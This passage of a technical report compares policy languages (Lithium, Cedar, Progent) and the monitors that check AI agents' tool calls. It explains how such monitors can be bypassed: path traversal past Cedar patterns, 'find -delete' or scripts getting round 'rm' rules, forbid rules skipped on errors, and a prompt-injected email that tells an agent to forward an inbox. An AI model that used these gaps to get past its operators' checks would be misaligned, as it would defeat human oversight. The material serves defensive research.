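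Lithium also excludes some queries that need reasoning by cases. File c2 in Section 1 was either a build output or a cache file, and the records did not show which. As a clause, this is BuildOutput(c2) ∨ CacheFile(c2). One literal matches R1a and the other matches R1b, so both are bipolar. Deriving the permission takes two steps, and the query is outside Lithium even though its answer is obvious.

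### The time bound and the number of variables

Lithium also drops the restriction on variables, but the running time then depends on how many variables a request leaves open. Let E₀ be the particular facts, E₁ the general statements and P the policies. For queries without equality, Halpern and Weissman prove the bound

O((|E₀| + T · |E₁ ∧ P|²) · log |E₀|)

The square comes from the pairs of clauses that may resolve. T covers the work of matching a clause with the facts:

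T = m²ᵏ · L · L′ · |Permitted(t, t′)|

In this bound, m is the number of terms in the facts, roughly the number of objects they mention. L and L′ are the lengths of the longest clause and the longest term in E₁ ∧ P. The exponent contains k, the largest number of unconstrained variables in any clause. A variable is constrained if it occurs in a Permitted literal that is not bipolar, because matching that literal with the request fixes the variable's value. The exponent is 2k because a derived clause can inherit k unconstrained variables from each parent.

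If no literal contains more than one unconstrained variable, the program can find a value for each variable separately, without trying combinations, so m²ᵏ drops to m. The rule about deployment and approval satisfies this condition. Its literal Approved(h, a) has two variables, but the request fixes a.

Halpern and Weissman consider the running time reasonable when k is less than three, which they expect to be the usual case. But with k = 2 and 1,000 objects, m²ᵏ is 10¹². At a billion steps a second, that takes about 17 minutes, far too long for a monitor that holds up a tool call. This is an upper bound, and a rule that does not combine with others needs only mᵏ combinations, or a million here. A company that uses Lithium in a monitor would still have reason to limit k in its rules.

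Separating permissions from prohibitions also lowers the bound. When R1 and R2 are in the same query, their Permitted literals are bipolar, so a and f count as unconstrained and the bound contains a factor of m⁴. Without R2, the request fixes both variables in R1, and the factor is only m, even with R3 in the environment.

Lithium's limit on bipolar literals controls how rules interact, but only the number of variables, k, controls the work within a rule. Lithium does not limit k, so a single rule can still involve a large search. The backup rule, which requires a route through different servers, is outside Lithium as written because of how it uses equality. An author can replace each inequality x₁≠x₂ with a literal Different(x₁, x₂) and list all pairs of different servers as facts. The rule then has no bipolar literals and belongs to Lithium, but finding a route is as hard as before. For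 20 servers, m²ᵏ is about 10⁵².

### Equality and thresholds

An unnegated equality in a clause can lead a program to generate many more clauses. For example, a rule might permit a deployment if two different people have approved it. Its condition includes h₁≠h₂, which becomes h₁=h₂ in clause form because conditions are negated there. A program would then have to consider the case where both names belong to the same person, and replace one name with the other throughout the remaining clauses. Lithium therefore excludes rules and general statements whose clauses contain an unnegated equality.

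Lithium allows equations among the particular facts, within limits. Suppose a network drive shows the file c3 under a second path, and the records contain the equation mnt_c3 = c3. The program groups all names for the same object, chooses one name from each group and substitutes it for the others everywhere. A request to delete mnt_c3 becomes a request to delete c3, and R2 applies. The substitution is safe as long as the equations do not imply that a term equals a part of itself or that two function terms are equal. The substitution can create new matches between literals, so the limit on bipolar literals applies to the query after the substitution.

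Threshold rules, which require a certain number of approvals or objections, need a workaround. Halpern and Weissman give the example of a club that rejects Alice if at least two people blackball her. A policy author can write this rule in Lithium if the environment stores the number of people who blackballed her instead of their names. The program that maintains the environment then does the counting.

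Stored numbers can violate Lithium's limits on equations. Suppose the records contain approvals(d1) = 2 and, for the number of earlier attempts, attempts(d1) = 2. Together these imply approvals(d1) = attempts(d1), an equation between two function terms, so the query is no longer in Lithium. After one more attempt, attempts(d1) would be 3 and the query would be in Lithium again. An author can prevent this by storing the numbers with predicates, such as ApprovalCount(d1, 2), which do not use equality.

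A program can check quickly whether a query belongs to Lithium. Checking the equality condition takes linear time, and checking the limit on bipolar literals takes quadratic time. If the particular facts contain no equations, the program can check the general statements and policies once after each edit instead of at every request. For a policy outside Lithium, Halpern and Weissman suggest a warning. The same procedure might still answer quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

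### Merging policies that contain prohibitions

Explicit prohibitions are most useful when several authors' rules have to work together. Halpern and Weissman describe a group of libraries that want to adopt common rules and first need to find where they disagree, for instance on whether minors may borrow adult books. If their policy language has only permissions, the combined rules are always consistent, because they all hold if everyone may do everything. Treating everything unmentioned as forbidden does not help, because almost any two policies would then appear to conflict, as in the hospital's comparison with government rules.

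In Lithium, the library that bars minors can write that rule as a prohibition, and resolving it with the other library's permission reveals the disagreement. In the same way, resolution alerts the build team and the security team to the question of files that are both temporary and protected before any agent asks to delete one.

Many other languages settle such conflicts with a general rule of precedence. XACML offers a setting under which any denial overrides all permissions. In the Flexible Authorization Framework, a policy language based on Datalog, forbidding an action does not logically contradict permitting it, and policy authors write overriding rules for actions that are both permitted and forbidden. Halpern and Weissman object that policy authors rarely intend to permit and forbid the same action, so an overriding rule hides a probable mistake that the author should know about.

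The objection is only partly convincing for an agent's monitor. If the rules contradict each other while the agent is running, the monitor still has to return a safe decision, and denial is a reasonable one. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi model Lithium with a separate decision, "error", for requests that the policy both permits and forbids, and they count an error as a refusal. A company could use resolution to find conflicts when it edits the rules and still let denials take precedence when the agent runs.

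Lithium and Datalog each allow some rules that the other excludes. The Datalog-based policy languages that Halpern and Weissman reviewed cannot state a prohibition as the logical negation of a permission. They also restrict function terms in conclusions. This excludes a rule that lets authorized people copy classified files from one secure server to another, if the rule names the action with a function of the file and the two servers. Datalog allows a rule's conclusion to feed back into its own condition, as in R4, but Lithium does not.

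### Evidence that the fragment is expressive enough

How much these restrictions matter depends on the rules people want to write. Halpern and Weissman collected policies from libraries ranging from small public ones to the Library of Congress, and could encode them in Lithium. They could also encode some US federal law, including large portions of the Privacy Rule, which regulates who may see electronic medical records, and the chapter of the US Code on eligibility for Social Security.

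All of these applications satisfied the limit on bipolar literals once definitions were substituted in and permissions were separated from prohibitions. The legislation needed these changes more than the library rules did. The Social Security rules, for example, define an "aged" person by age, residence and either citizenship or immigration status. The applications also satisfied the restrictions on equality, except that threshold rules needed stored counts.

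These results are encouraging but limited. Halpern and Weissman did the encoding themselves and don't report how many rules they examined or how many needed rewriting. They call their collection "certainly not a proof of anything", though it raised their confidence. The rules were also written for people. Readers and benefit claimants do not appoint sub-agents or issue hundreds of requests an hour, so the collection provides little evidence of how often agent policies would need rules like R4 and R5.

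Halpern and Weissman report that large parts of XrML and ODRL, two languages for digital licenses, can be translated into Lithium. In *A Formal Foundation for XrML*, Halpern and Weissman (2008) prove that whether a permission follows from a set of XrML licenses is undecidable in general, so no translation could cover the whole language. For a slightly restricted part of XrML, the question can be answered in polynomial time. XrML has no negation, so it cannot express "customers may not edit the software". But its licenses can depend on what other people's licenses imply, which Lithium cannot express without an additional operator.

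ODRL is closer to what a company might want for agents, because its agreements can limit how often someone uses a permission. For example, an agreement can let Alice and Bob print a report five times in total. Pucella and Weissman, in *A Formal Foundation for ODRL*, show that permission queries for a representative part of the language are decidable but NP-hard. The hardness comes at least partly from one construct that the language's specification does not define clearly. Without that construct, the queries take polynomial time. When such usage limits are translated into Lithium, the environment supplies the number of earlier uses, as it does the number of objections to Alice's club membership.

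The restrictions are hard to explain to people who do not know logic. By 2003, Halpern and Weissman had built a prototype with a reasoning engine and an interface that let nonlogicians enter policies and ask questions about them. Weissman and Carl Lagoze later created Rosetta, a set of templates for somewhat stilted English sentences that a program can convert to Lithium. Halpern and Weissman were still designing usability tests for it in 2006. Lithium appears to have no later implementation and no published application to AI agents, so its speed and convenience in an agent's monitor remain untested.

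## Cedar: policies checked by translation to a solver

AWS uses the Cedar language for policies on agents' tool calls. Whether a Cedar rule matches a request depends only on the request and the stored data, not on other rules. This is stricter than Lithium, where two rules can together support a conclusion. In return, a Cedar rule's condition can use "or", arithmetic, simple text patterns and sets. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the language and a compiler that translates its policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can then check all possible requests at once.

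### Permit and forbid rules

A Cedar rule begins with its effect, permit or forbid. A scope then restricts the principal, the action and the resource (the object that the action affects), and an optional condition follows after "when" or "unless". R1 and R2 from the running example become

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_file",
  resource in Folder::"temporary"
);

forbid (
  principal,
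  action == Action::"delete_file",
  resource
) when { resource.protected };
```

Cedar calls objects such as agents, files and folders entities. An entity can have attributes, such as whether a file is protected, and other entities as parents. A file's parent is the folder that contains it. Folders can be inside other folders, but no chain of parents may lead back to its starting point. The operator "in" tests whether one entity is the same as another or lies below it at any depth. This hierarchy serves the same purpose as R3. If the company keeps its build and cache folders inside the temporary folder, the permit rule covers every file in them.

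Cedar's hierarchy also handles a rule that Lithium excludes, that a folder inside a protected folder is protected. A policy can forbid deleting anything in Folder::"protected", at any depth of nesting. The stored data list every entity above a file, so the test is a single lookup. Ordinary code still has to compile this list, as in the workaround for Lithium, but Cedar's analysis takes into account that the list must describe a proper hierarchy.

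A schema declares which types of entity exist, what attributes they have and which requests make sense:

```
entity Agent;
entity Folder in [Folder];
entity File in [Folder] { protected: Bool };
action delete_file appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [File]
};
```

Cedar's validator checks each rule against the schema before the rule takes effect. According to Cedar's documentation, it catches mistakes such as misspelled attributes and arithmetic on the wrong types. If the schema marks an attribute as optional, the validator also requires the rule to test that the attribute exists before using it. The validator checks a rule separately for each kind of request. The scope of the forbid rule above limits it to delete_file, so the rule remains valid if the company later adds an action on databases, which have no protected attribute.

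### What Cedar leaves out

A condition can use four variables: the principal, the action, the resource and the context. The context is a record of other data about the request, such as the current time. The request fixes the values of all four. In Lithium's terms, a Cedar rule has no unconstrained variables, so Cedar can decide a request without searching for suitable values.

This also means that Cedar has no quantifiers. A rule can test whether a particular person is among a file's approvers, but it cannot require that at least one approver have a higher clearance than the file. The application would have to check that and put the result in the context. The backup rule from Section 2, which needs a route through different servers, can be written only if the author lists every permitted route.

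Cedar leaves out loops to limit how long a decision can take. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says that evaluation usually takes time proportional to the size of the input, and at worst quadratic time if conditions contain certain set operations. Rules also cannot change or store data, so the application must supply a count for the daily limit in R5, unless the company uses one of the extensions in Section 7. R4 cannot be expressed directly, because a rule for a sub-agent cannot refer to what the rules permit its appointing agent to do.

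In 2024, Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's speed with that of OpenFGA, which derives permissions from stored relationships between users and objects, and Rego, a policy language based on Datalog. They wrote the rules of three example applications in all three languages and timed 100,000 random requests at each of several data sizes. Averaged over the sizes, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. When a document-sharing example grew from 5 to 50 users, groups, documents and folders, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds, and Rego's rose from 76 to 676.

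Only part of this difference is due to the restrictions on conditions. Rego has no built-in hierarchy, so its policies recomputed group membership for every request. Cutler and colleagues write that computing it in advance would make Rego scale much better, but would move part of the access logic into the application. They also used a version of OpenFGA's data store meant mainly for debugging.

Scopes speed up decisions when there are many rules, because the authorizer, the program that decides requests, can index rules by the principal and resource named in their scopes. Suppose builder asks to delete c1, which is in the cache folder inside the temporary folder. A rule can apply only if its scope names either builder or no principal, and either c1, cache, temporary or no resource. The authorizer therefore has eight combinations to look up, no matter how many rules the company has. In versions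 of two example applications with many narrow rules, this indexing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

### From a policy to a formula

Policy analysis does not use a particular request or particular data. For example, a policy author might want to know whether the two deletion rules allow any request at all. *SymCert* (Torlak 2026) carries out this check for an online learning platform, and the same steps work for deleting files.

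The compiler first translates each Cedar type into a type in the solver's language. Booleans stay Booleans, and integers become sequences of 64 bits. A file becomes a value with one text field for its name. The file's attributes become a record with one Boolean field, protected.

The analysis must cover every possible collection of files and folders, so the compiler represents the stored data with uninterpreted functions, about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Let above(x) be the set of folders above a file or folder x, and let protected(x) be the value of the protected attribute of a file x. (The compiler uses separate above functions for files and folders.) The file in the request becomes an unknown constant, r.

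Each expression becomes an option value, which is some(v) if evaluation produces the value v, and none if it ends in an error. With T for the temporary folder, the two rules become

permit rule: some(T ∈ above(r))

forbid rule: some(protected(r))

A rule matches a request only if its value is some(true). Since forbid rules override permit rules, the policy allows the deletion of r exactly when

T ∈ above(r) ∧ ¬protected(r)

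Neither rule can produce `none`, because the schema requires every file to have the `protected` attribute. But the validator cannot rule out all arithmetic errors. The condition `context.attempts + 1 > 3` produces an error if `attempts` is the largest 64-bit integer. The compiler translates this condition into a term that equals `none` in that case, so the analysis treats the rule as the authorizer would.

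The solver then searches for a file `r` and functions `above` and `protected` that make the formula true. If there are none, the policy denies every request.

### Hierarchies without cycles

So far, nothing stops the solver from choosing impossible data. Suppose a faulty rule requires the cache folder to be in the temporary folder and the temporary folder to be in the cache folder. No proper hierarchy satisfies this, so the rule never matches. But the solver could set above(cache) = {temporary} and above(temporary) = {cache}, and the analysis would wrongly report that the rule can match.

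The obvious remedy is to add two general statements:

∀x (x ∉ above(x))

∀x∀y (y ∈ above(x) ⇒ above(y) ⊆ above(x))

The first excludes cycles. The second makes the hierarchy transitive, so everything above a folder's parent is also above the folder. Both are true of every proper hierarchy, but they reintroduce quantifiers. Halpern and Weissman's second theorem showed that even formulas with only ∀ can be undecidable when they contain functions. A solver has no procedure that always finishes for such formulas, and Cutler and colleagues write that it may run out of time or return "unknown".

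Their solution relies on the fact that a policy can refer to only finitely many entities. The compiler collects every expression in the policy that stands for an entity, a collection that Cutler and colleagues call the footprint, and states the two requirements only for its members. This is called grounding. The faulty rule's condition mentions cache and temporary, so the compiler adds

1. cache ∉ above(cache)
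2. temporary ∉ above(temporary)
3. temporary ∈ above(cache) ⇒ above(temporary) ⊆ above(cache)
4. cache ∈ above(temporary) ⇒ above(cache) ⊆ above(temporary)

These four statements rule out the false alarm. If each folder were above the other, then by statement 3 everything above temporary, including cache, would also be above cache. Cache would then be above itself, which contradicts statement 1. The formula no longer has quantifiers, and the solver can handle its other parts with procedures that always finish. Grounding therefore shows that the original question was decidable all along, even though the version with quantifiers fell into an undecidable class.

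For the deletion policy, the footprint contains r and T. The compiler adds T ∉ above(T) and T ∈ above(r) ⇒ above(T) ⊆ above(r), and the solver finds a solution, such as an unprotected file in the temporary folder. The solution may still include impossible relations among other folders, such as a folder called "all" that is above every folder, including itself. Torlak's program repairs this by keeping the solver's solution for the footprint and placing nothing above any other entity. Evaluating the policy never involves checking what is above those other entities, so the repair does not change the decision. The program then keeps only the entities that appear in the policy or the solution, which gives the policy's author a concrete request and a finite set of files and folders to inspect.

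### What the solver's answer guarantees

Given two conditions that both fit the schema, the compiler produces a formula stating that one is true and the other is not (an error counts as "not true"), and adds the grounded statements about the hierarchy. The main theorem of Cutler and colleagues is that this formula has no solution exactly when the two conditions are true for the same requests and data.

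The theorem guarantees that the analysis is sound and complete. Soundness means that the analysis misses no counterexample, so if it reports that two policies are equivalent, they are. Completeness means that it raises no false alarms, so if it reports a difference, the policies give different decisions on some possible request. Zelkova, an older AWS tool that analyzes policies for the company's cloud services, is sound but not complete, according to Torlak.

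Cutler and colleagues proved their result on paper. Torlak's SymCert provides computer-checked proofs in the language Lean for all features of Cedar 4.4, and adds the step that turns a solver's solution into a finite example. The proofs are almost 22,000 lines long, about ten times the length of the programs they cover.

The proofs assume that the solver is correct, that the data fit the schema, and that the data define every entity mentioned in the policy, the request or the data. Torlak notes that without the last assumption, missing entities could violate almost any interesting property. A proof that no agent can delete a protected file therefore does not cover an application that supplies incomplete records.

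SymCert includes five verified analyses. Each covers all requests and data that fit the schema.

| Analysis | What it checks | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | The policy allows no request | Finding out whether a new forbid rule blocks every deletion |
| Allows all | The policy allows every request | Finding a condition that excludes nothing |
| Implies | A second policy allows everything the first allows | Comparing a team's policy with a company-wide one |
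| Equivalent | Two policies allow the same requests | Confirming that a rewrite changed no decision |
| Disjoint | No request satisfies both policies | Confirming that two teams' permissions do not overlap |

Torlak wrote and verified all five in one working day because they share most of their code and proofs. A Rust version now runs in an AWS service, and developers compare it with the Lean version every day on random inputs.

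The analyses are fast on small policies. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues rewrote each of their three example policies, replacing rules about lists of actions with separate rules for each action, and tested whether the solver could confirm that the rewrite was correct. Generating and solving the formulas took 75 milliseconds on average. The researchers then made the rewrites incorrect by adding an action to the schema that belonged to one of the listed actions, which the original rules covered but the separate rules did not. Checking the incorrect versions took slightly longer, at most about 134 milliseconds.

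In 2026, Torlak applied a demonstration tool to eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published to teach people how to use the language. For each application, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found two possible mistakes in each of three applications. These involved redundant rules and rules that unintentionally covered the same requests as others.

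The largest of these applications has only 15 rules. Checking it took 448 queries and 7 seconds in total, because the tool compares rules in pairs for each kind of request. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules, so a company with a thousand rules could need thousands of times as many queries. Each query might still be quick, but Torlak's results do not cover policies of that size.

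### Refunds and discounts

AWS's June 2025 post *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that uses such queries to look for likely mistakes. In May 2026, AWS illustrated several of them with policies for a shop's customer-service agent.

One rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and the customer's tier is "Platinum". The author meant "or". A customer has only one tier, so the condition can never be true. The solver finds no solution, and the tool reports an impossible condition. Another rule permits bulk discounts if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 items, or comes from a Platinum customer. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the rule allows every bulk discount. Both rules fit the schema, so the validator would accept them.

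A shadowed permit is a rule that has no effect because another permit rule already allows every request it allows. One of AWS's examples permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another permits any refund under $500. If both rules were in the same policy, the Gold rule would be shadowed. The solver would detect this by searching for a request that satisfies the Gold rule but not the general one and finding none. A shadowed rule does no immediate harm, but if an administrator deleted the Gold rule to stop refunds for Gold customers, the refunds would continue.

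A permit rule can also have no effect because of a forbid rule. AWS combines the Gold rule with a rule that forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The forbid rule covers every request that the Gold rule would permit, so the Gold rule never allows anything.

When someone edits a policy, the tool searches for requests that only the new version allows, then for requests that only the old version allows. Depending on which searches succeed, the new policy is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Take the edited discount rule from Section 1. With q for the number of items and L for "the order includes limited-edition products", the two versions allow a discount when

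old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The new version allows an order that the old one denies exactly when L is true and q is between 50 and 200. It also allows every order that the old one allows, so the tool reports "more permissive" for discounts. It reports "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit did not touch. These results show the author which action changed, but only a person can judge whether the change was intended.

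These comparisons can reveal where a prohibition blocks more than an exception would. In AWS's 2025 example, a photo-sharing application lets users see their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits this rule into separate rules and adds one that forbids access to private files. The new policy is less permissive because the forbid rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving "unless the file is private" into the rule for public images makes the new policy equivalent to the original.

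In the AWS service for agents, the analysis runs when someone attaches policies to a gateway. If it finds an error of this kind, the operation fails and the author gets a description of the problem.

### Worst cases

Cedar's analyses always finish in principle, but no known method guarantees that they finish in polynomial time. A policy author can write any Boolean formula as a Cedar condition, with one context field for each variable. Deciding whether that policy can ever match then requires deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Solvers usually do far better than trying every combination of values, as the timings suggest, but nobody can guarantee this for every policy.

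Lithium's permission queries take polynomial time if the number of unconstrained variables has a fixed limit, but each query concerns only one request, possibly with incomplete facts. A Cedar analysis covers every request and every possible set of data. For a monitor with complete records, Cedar has the better guarantee, because it decides each request in at most quadratic time without search.

Datalog's more expressive rules make policies harder to compare. Cutler and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent, so a complete comparison tool for Rego would be difficult to build.

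### A different meaning of "conflict"

Every combination of matching rules in a Cedar policy leads to exactly one decision, so the policy cannot contradict itself as a Lithium policy can. Cedar therefore needs no consistency query.

AWS nevertheless uses the word "conflict" for the Gold refund example, meaning that a forbid rule cancels everything a permit rule allows. The deletion rules do not conflict in this sense, because the permit rule still allows agents to delete unprotected temporary files. The tool reports nothing about c3, the protected cache file.

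This is reasonable for rules that the author intends as general limits, which is how AWS recommends using forbid rules. But it loses the warning that Lithium gives when a build team's permission and a security team's prohibition overlap on files that neither team had considered. A Cedar author can recover this warning with the disjointness analysis by copying the security team's rule, changing the copy's effect from forbid to permit, and checking whether the copy and the build team's rule are disjoint. The solver finds a file that is both temporary and protected, and the teams can decide whether they meant to deny its deletion. But they have to think to run this check, whereas Lithium reports the overlap whenever someone checks the policy for consistency.

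### Rules that end in an error

If evaluating a rule ends in an error, Cedar skips the rule, which then plays no part in the decision (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Cedar's source code contains only this way of handling errors, although the developers debated others, according to a comment in the code.

Cedar skips a rule whose condition ends in an error because a rule matches only if its condition is true. Skipping also keeps rules independent. If any error led to a denial, one faulty rule that applies to all principals and resources could stop every agent in the company from doing anything.

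When Cedar skips a permit rule after an error, it can only remove a permission, but when it skips a forbid rule, a permit rule may allow a request that should have been denied. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example in which one rule lets everyone connect to any server and another forbids connections to an administrative server unless the context field viaAdminNetwork is true. For connections from other networks, the application leaves this field out instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then ends in an error on exactly the connections it should block, and Cedar allows them.

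Skipping also causes the problem described in Section 1, where builder is allowed to delete c3 if the file's protected label fails to load. Validating the policies doesn't prevent this, because validation rules out type errors only for requests and data that fit the schema. If all data about c3 are missing, Cedar denies the request, because nothing then shows that the file is in the temporary folder.

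Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* includes a test of whether a system still enforces its prohibitions when run-time errors occur. Rego failed it. The testers also marked Cedar as failing, but they predicted that result without running the test. Teleport's own product passed, but the testers advise against using their results to rank the systems.

An author can protect against missing data by declaring the attribute optional and testing for it in the rule. The way the test is written matters. The condition

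```
when { resource has protected && resource.protected }
```

satisfies the validator, but it is false if the attribute is missing, so the forbid rule does not apply and builder can still delete c3. The safe version forbids deletion

```
unless { resource has protected && !resource.protected }
```

With this condition, agents can delete a file only if it is recorded as not protected. The validator accepts both versions because it checks only that the rule cannot cause a type error.

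The application can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. This takes little extra code, because the authorizer returns a list of the rules it skipped, and it protects against unnoticed faults in forbid rules. But a single faulty rule can then block every request it applies to, which is the problem that skipping avoids.

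## Representing tool calls and the facts around them

The rules in the previous sections depend on a program that can turn an agent's tool call into a logical request with a principal, an action and an object. This is easy for many tools, but no program can do it reliably for a tool that runs arbitrary commands. Even when the request is clear, the decision can be wrong if the facts it relies on are wrong or missing.

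### One action per tool

AWS's *Policy Overview*, part of the documentation for its service that checks agents' tool calls, shows the translation for a refund. The agent calls the tool process_refund for order 12345, with the amount 450. The gateway combines this call with an identity token, a record from the login system that identifies the user, and builds a Cedar request:

| Part of the request | Value | Source |
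|---|---|---|
| Principal | user-123 | Subject field of the token |
| Principal's tags | Username "refund-agent", role "admin" | Other fields of the token |
| Action | RefundTool__process_refund | Name of the tool |
| Resource | The gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | Arguments of the call |

A rule can then permit refunds if the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500, so this refund goes through.

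A program can also generate the Cedar schema, because an MCP tool list already contains each tool's name and the types of its arguments. For a tool that deletes files, the generated declaration might be

```
action "FileTool__delete_file" appliesTo {
  principal: [OAuthUser],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: { input: { path: String } }
};
```

Cedar's validator can then check rules against this declaration. Some types do not carry over exactly. For example, Cedar has no floating-point numbers, so fractional amounts become decimals with at most four places.

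In Lithium, a tool call becomes a function term such as delete(c1), with one argument for each argument of the tool. Lithium has no built-in arithmetic, so to apply the limit on refunds, the environment would have to include LessThan(450, 500) as a fact.

In the AWS encoding, the resource is the gateway, and the file appears only as text in an argument. A rule therefore can't use Cedar's folder hierarchy and has to compare text instead:

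```
when { context.input.path like "/build/cache/*" }
```

An asterisk in a Cedar pattern matches any sequence of characters, so a pattern such as /build/cache/* also matches /build/cache/../../data/customers.db. But ".." means "the folder above", so that path leads to /data/customers.db. Some program has to resolve the path before Cedar checks it. A company that builds its own Cedar requests can avoid the problem by looking up the file and making it the resource.

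Prohibitions that rely on tool names can also easily have gaps. R2 forbids deleting protected files, so its Cedar version must list every tool that can delete something. If the server later adds a tool called purge_folder, the forbid rule does not cover it, and a broad permit rule may let it through. The tools' own descriptions are not a safe basis for updating the list. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) assumes that attackers may control the descriptions that the model reads, and requires a separate tool registry controlled by the operator.

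### Where the name and arguments stop revealing the effect

A call to delete_file is close to ideal, because its name and path specify the action and the file. A call to edit_file also specifies everything the tool will do, since its arguments are a path and the new content, but the effect that matters to the company may come later. Suppose a scheduled job runs the script build.sh every midnight. If builder adds one line to this script, the job may delete a database the next time it runs. A rule can specify which files builder may edit, but it cannot reliably separate harmless edits from harmful ones, because the difference depends on what the new text does when it runs.

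With run_command, the schema only establishes that the argument is a string. A rule that forbids commands beginning with "rm" stops `rm /data/c3`, but not these two:

```
find /data -name c3 -delete
python cleanup.py
```

The second command doesn't mention deletion or the file. Its effect depends on the contents of cleanup.py, which the agent may have written a minute earlier with a permitted edit.

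More powerful text patterns would not solve this. A command can run a program and then delete c3 once the program stops. Deciding whether such a command deletes c3 means deciding whether the program stops, and as Section 2 explained, no procedure can do this for every program. So no condition that a monitor can always evaluate is true of exactly the commands that delete c3. A monitor can still allow only a fixed list of commands, which is safe as long as the agent cannot change the programs and files that those commands use.

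Graphical interfaces cause a similar problem. An agent that operates a screen may call click(412, 230), and the effect depends on which button is at that position.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to a website. Each rule applies at the level where the relevant information is available. An agent turns a general instruction directly into low-level actions, so a policy writer thinks in terms of "customer records" and "temporary files", while the monitor has to check a shell command.

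### Checking each operation

One remedy is to check each operation a script performs without analyzing the script itself. AWS released a tool for this, Trusted Remote Execution, on May 4, 2026 (Freestone, 2026, *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*). According to AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, the agent writes its script in Rhai, a small language that on its own has no access to files, networks or other programs. The script can reach the system only through functions the tool provides, and each function evaluates a Cedar policy before it acts.

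In an example from the Trusted Remote Execution project, a user asks an agent to clean up old temporary files, and the agent's script tries to delete /etc/passwd, the system's list of user accounts. The policy permits deletions only inside one folder, so the script gets an error and the file stays. It doesn't matter how the script computed the file name, because the name is a definite value by the time the script calls the delete function. Whether a script will ever delete a given file is undecidable, but it is easy to check at each call whether the script may delete the file it has named.

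The file is now the resource, so rules can use the folder hierarchy again. Another of the project's examples permits opening and reading files under the condition

```
when { resource in file_system::Dir::"/tmp/rex" }
```

In this example, the owner of the machine stores the policy in the document that starts the scripts, and Trusted Remote Execution takes only the script from the caller, so an agent can't loosen the rules by sending a different policy. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* reports that the functions use file descriptors (handles to files that are already open) instead of paths where possible. This gives some protection against an attacker who replaces the file at a path with a link to another file between the check and the operation.

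The main drawback is that agents have to work in Rhai with the functions provided. These cover files, networking, processes and system information. Existing shell scripts and Python programs cannot run under the tool without a rewrite. The checks also do not cover what other programs do once a script starts them. If the policy lets a script restart a service, Cedar checks the restart but not what the service does afterwards.

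A refusal may also come too late. If a script deletes 100 files one at a time and the policy forbids deleting the sixtieth, the first 59 are already gone when the refusal comes. If a single tool call had listed all 100 files, the system could have checked them all and refused the call before any were deleted.

Low-level checks also lose information about the reason for an action. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a file write looks the same to the operating system whether it serves the user's task or follows instructions an attacker planted in the agent's memory. Checking only the tool call is not enough either, because a malicious tool can pass the check and then start other programs. *AgentKernel* therefore evaluates the tool call first, including the agent's identity and the origin of its inputs, and derives a list of permitted low-level operations. The operating system then enforces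 this list while the tool runs.

### What rules over tool names and arguments achieve

Many agents have no command line. For an assistant that handles email, calendars and payments, the tool names and arguments reveal most of what a call will do, and simple rules can stop many attacks. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested *Progent*, a system of such rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as numerical limits, lists of accepted values and regular expressions (a type of text pattern that Cedar lacks). As in Cedar, forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent usually gets a message with the reason, so it can try something else.

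A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because an attacker might influence these proposals, an SMT solver compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. For each tool, let Allowed(P, v) mean that P allows a call with the argument values v. The solver checks whether

∀v (Allowed(P′, v) ⇒ Allowed(P, v))

If this is true for every tool, the new policy allows nothing the old one did not, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change expands what the policy allows and needs approval.

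Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. This requires three more tools, so the policy change needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name, which Progent accepts automatically. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. No rule allows sending email, so the attempt fails. If the attacker's text leads the model to propose such a rule, the solver reports an expansion.

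Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Success on legitimate tasks stayed about the same, whereas the read-only policy in the LEANGUARD experiments blocked most legitimate work. The two experiments used different models, but a policy written for each task has an obvious advantage over one that has to suit all tasks.

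In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's check could not have stopped any attack. The protection came from the rules that the language model wrote. The initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. This review may be practical, since only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

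On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge stopped all the attacks.

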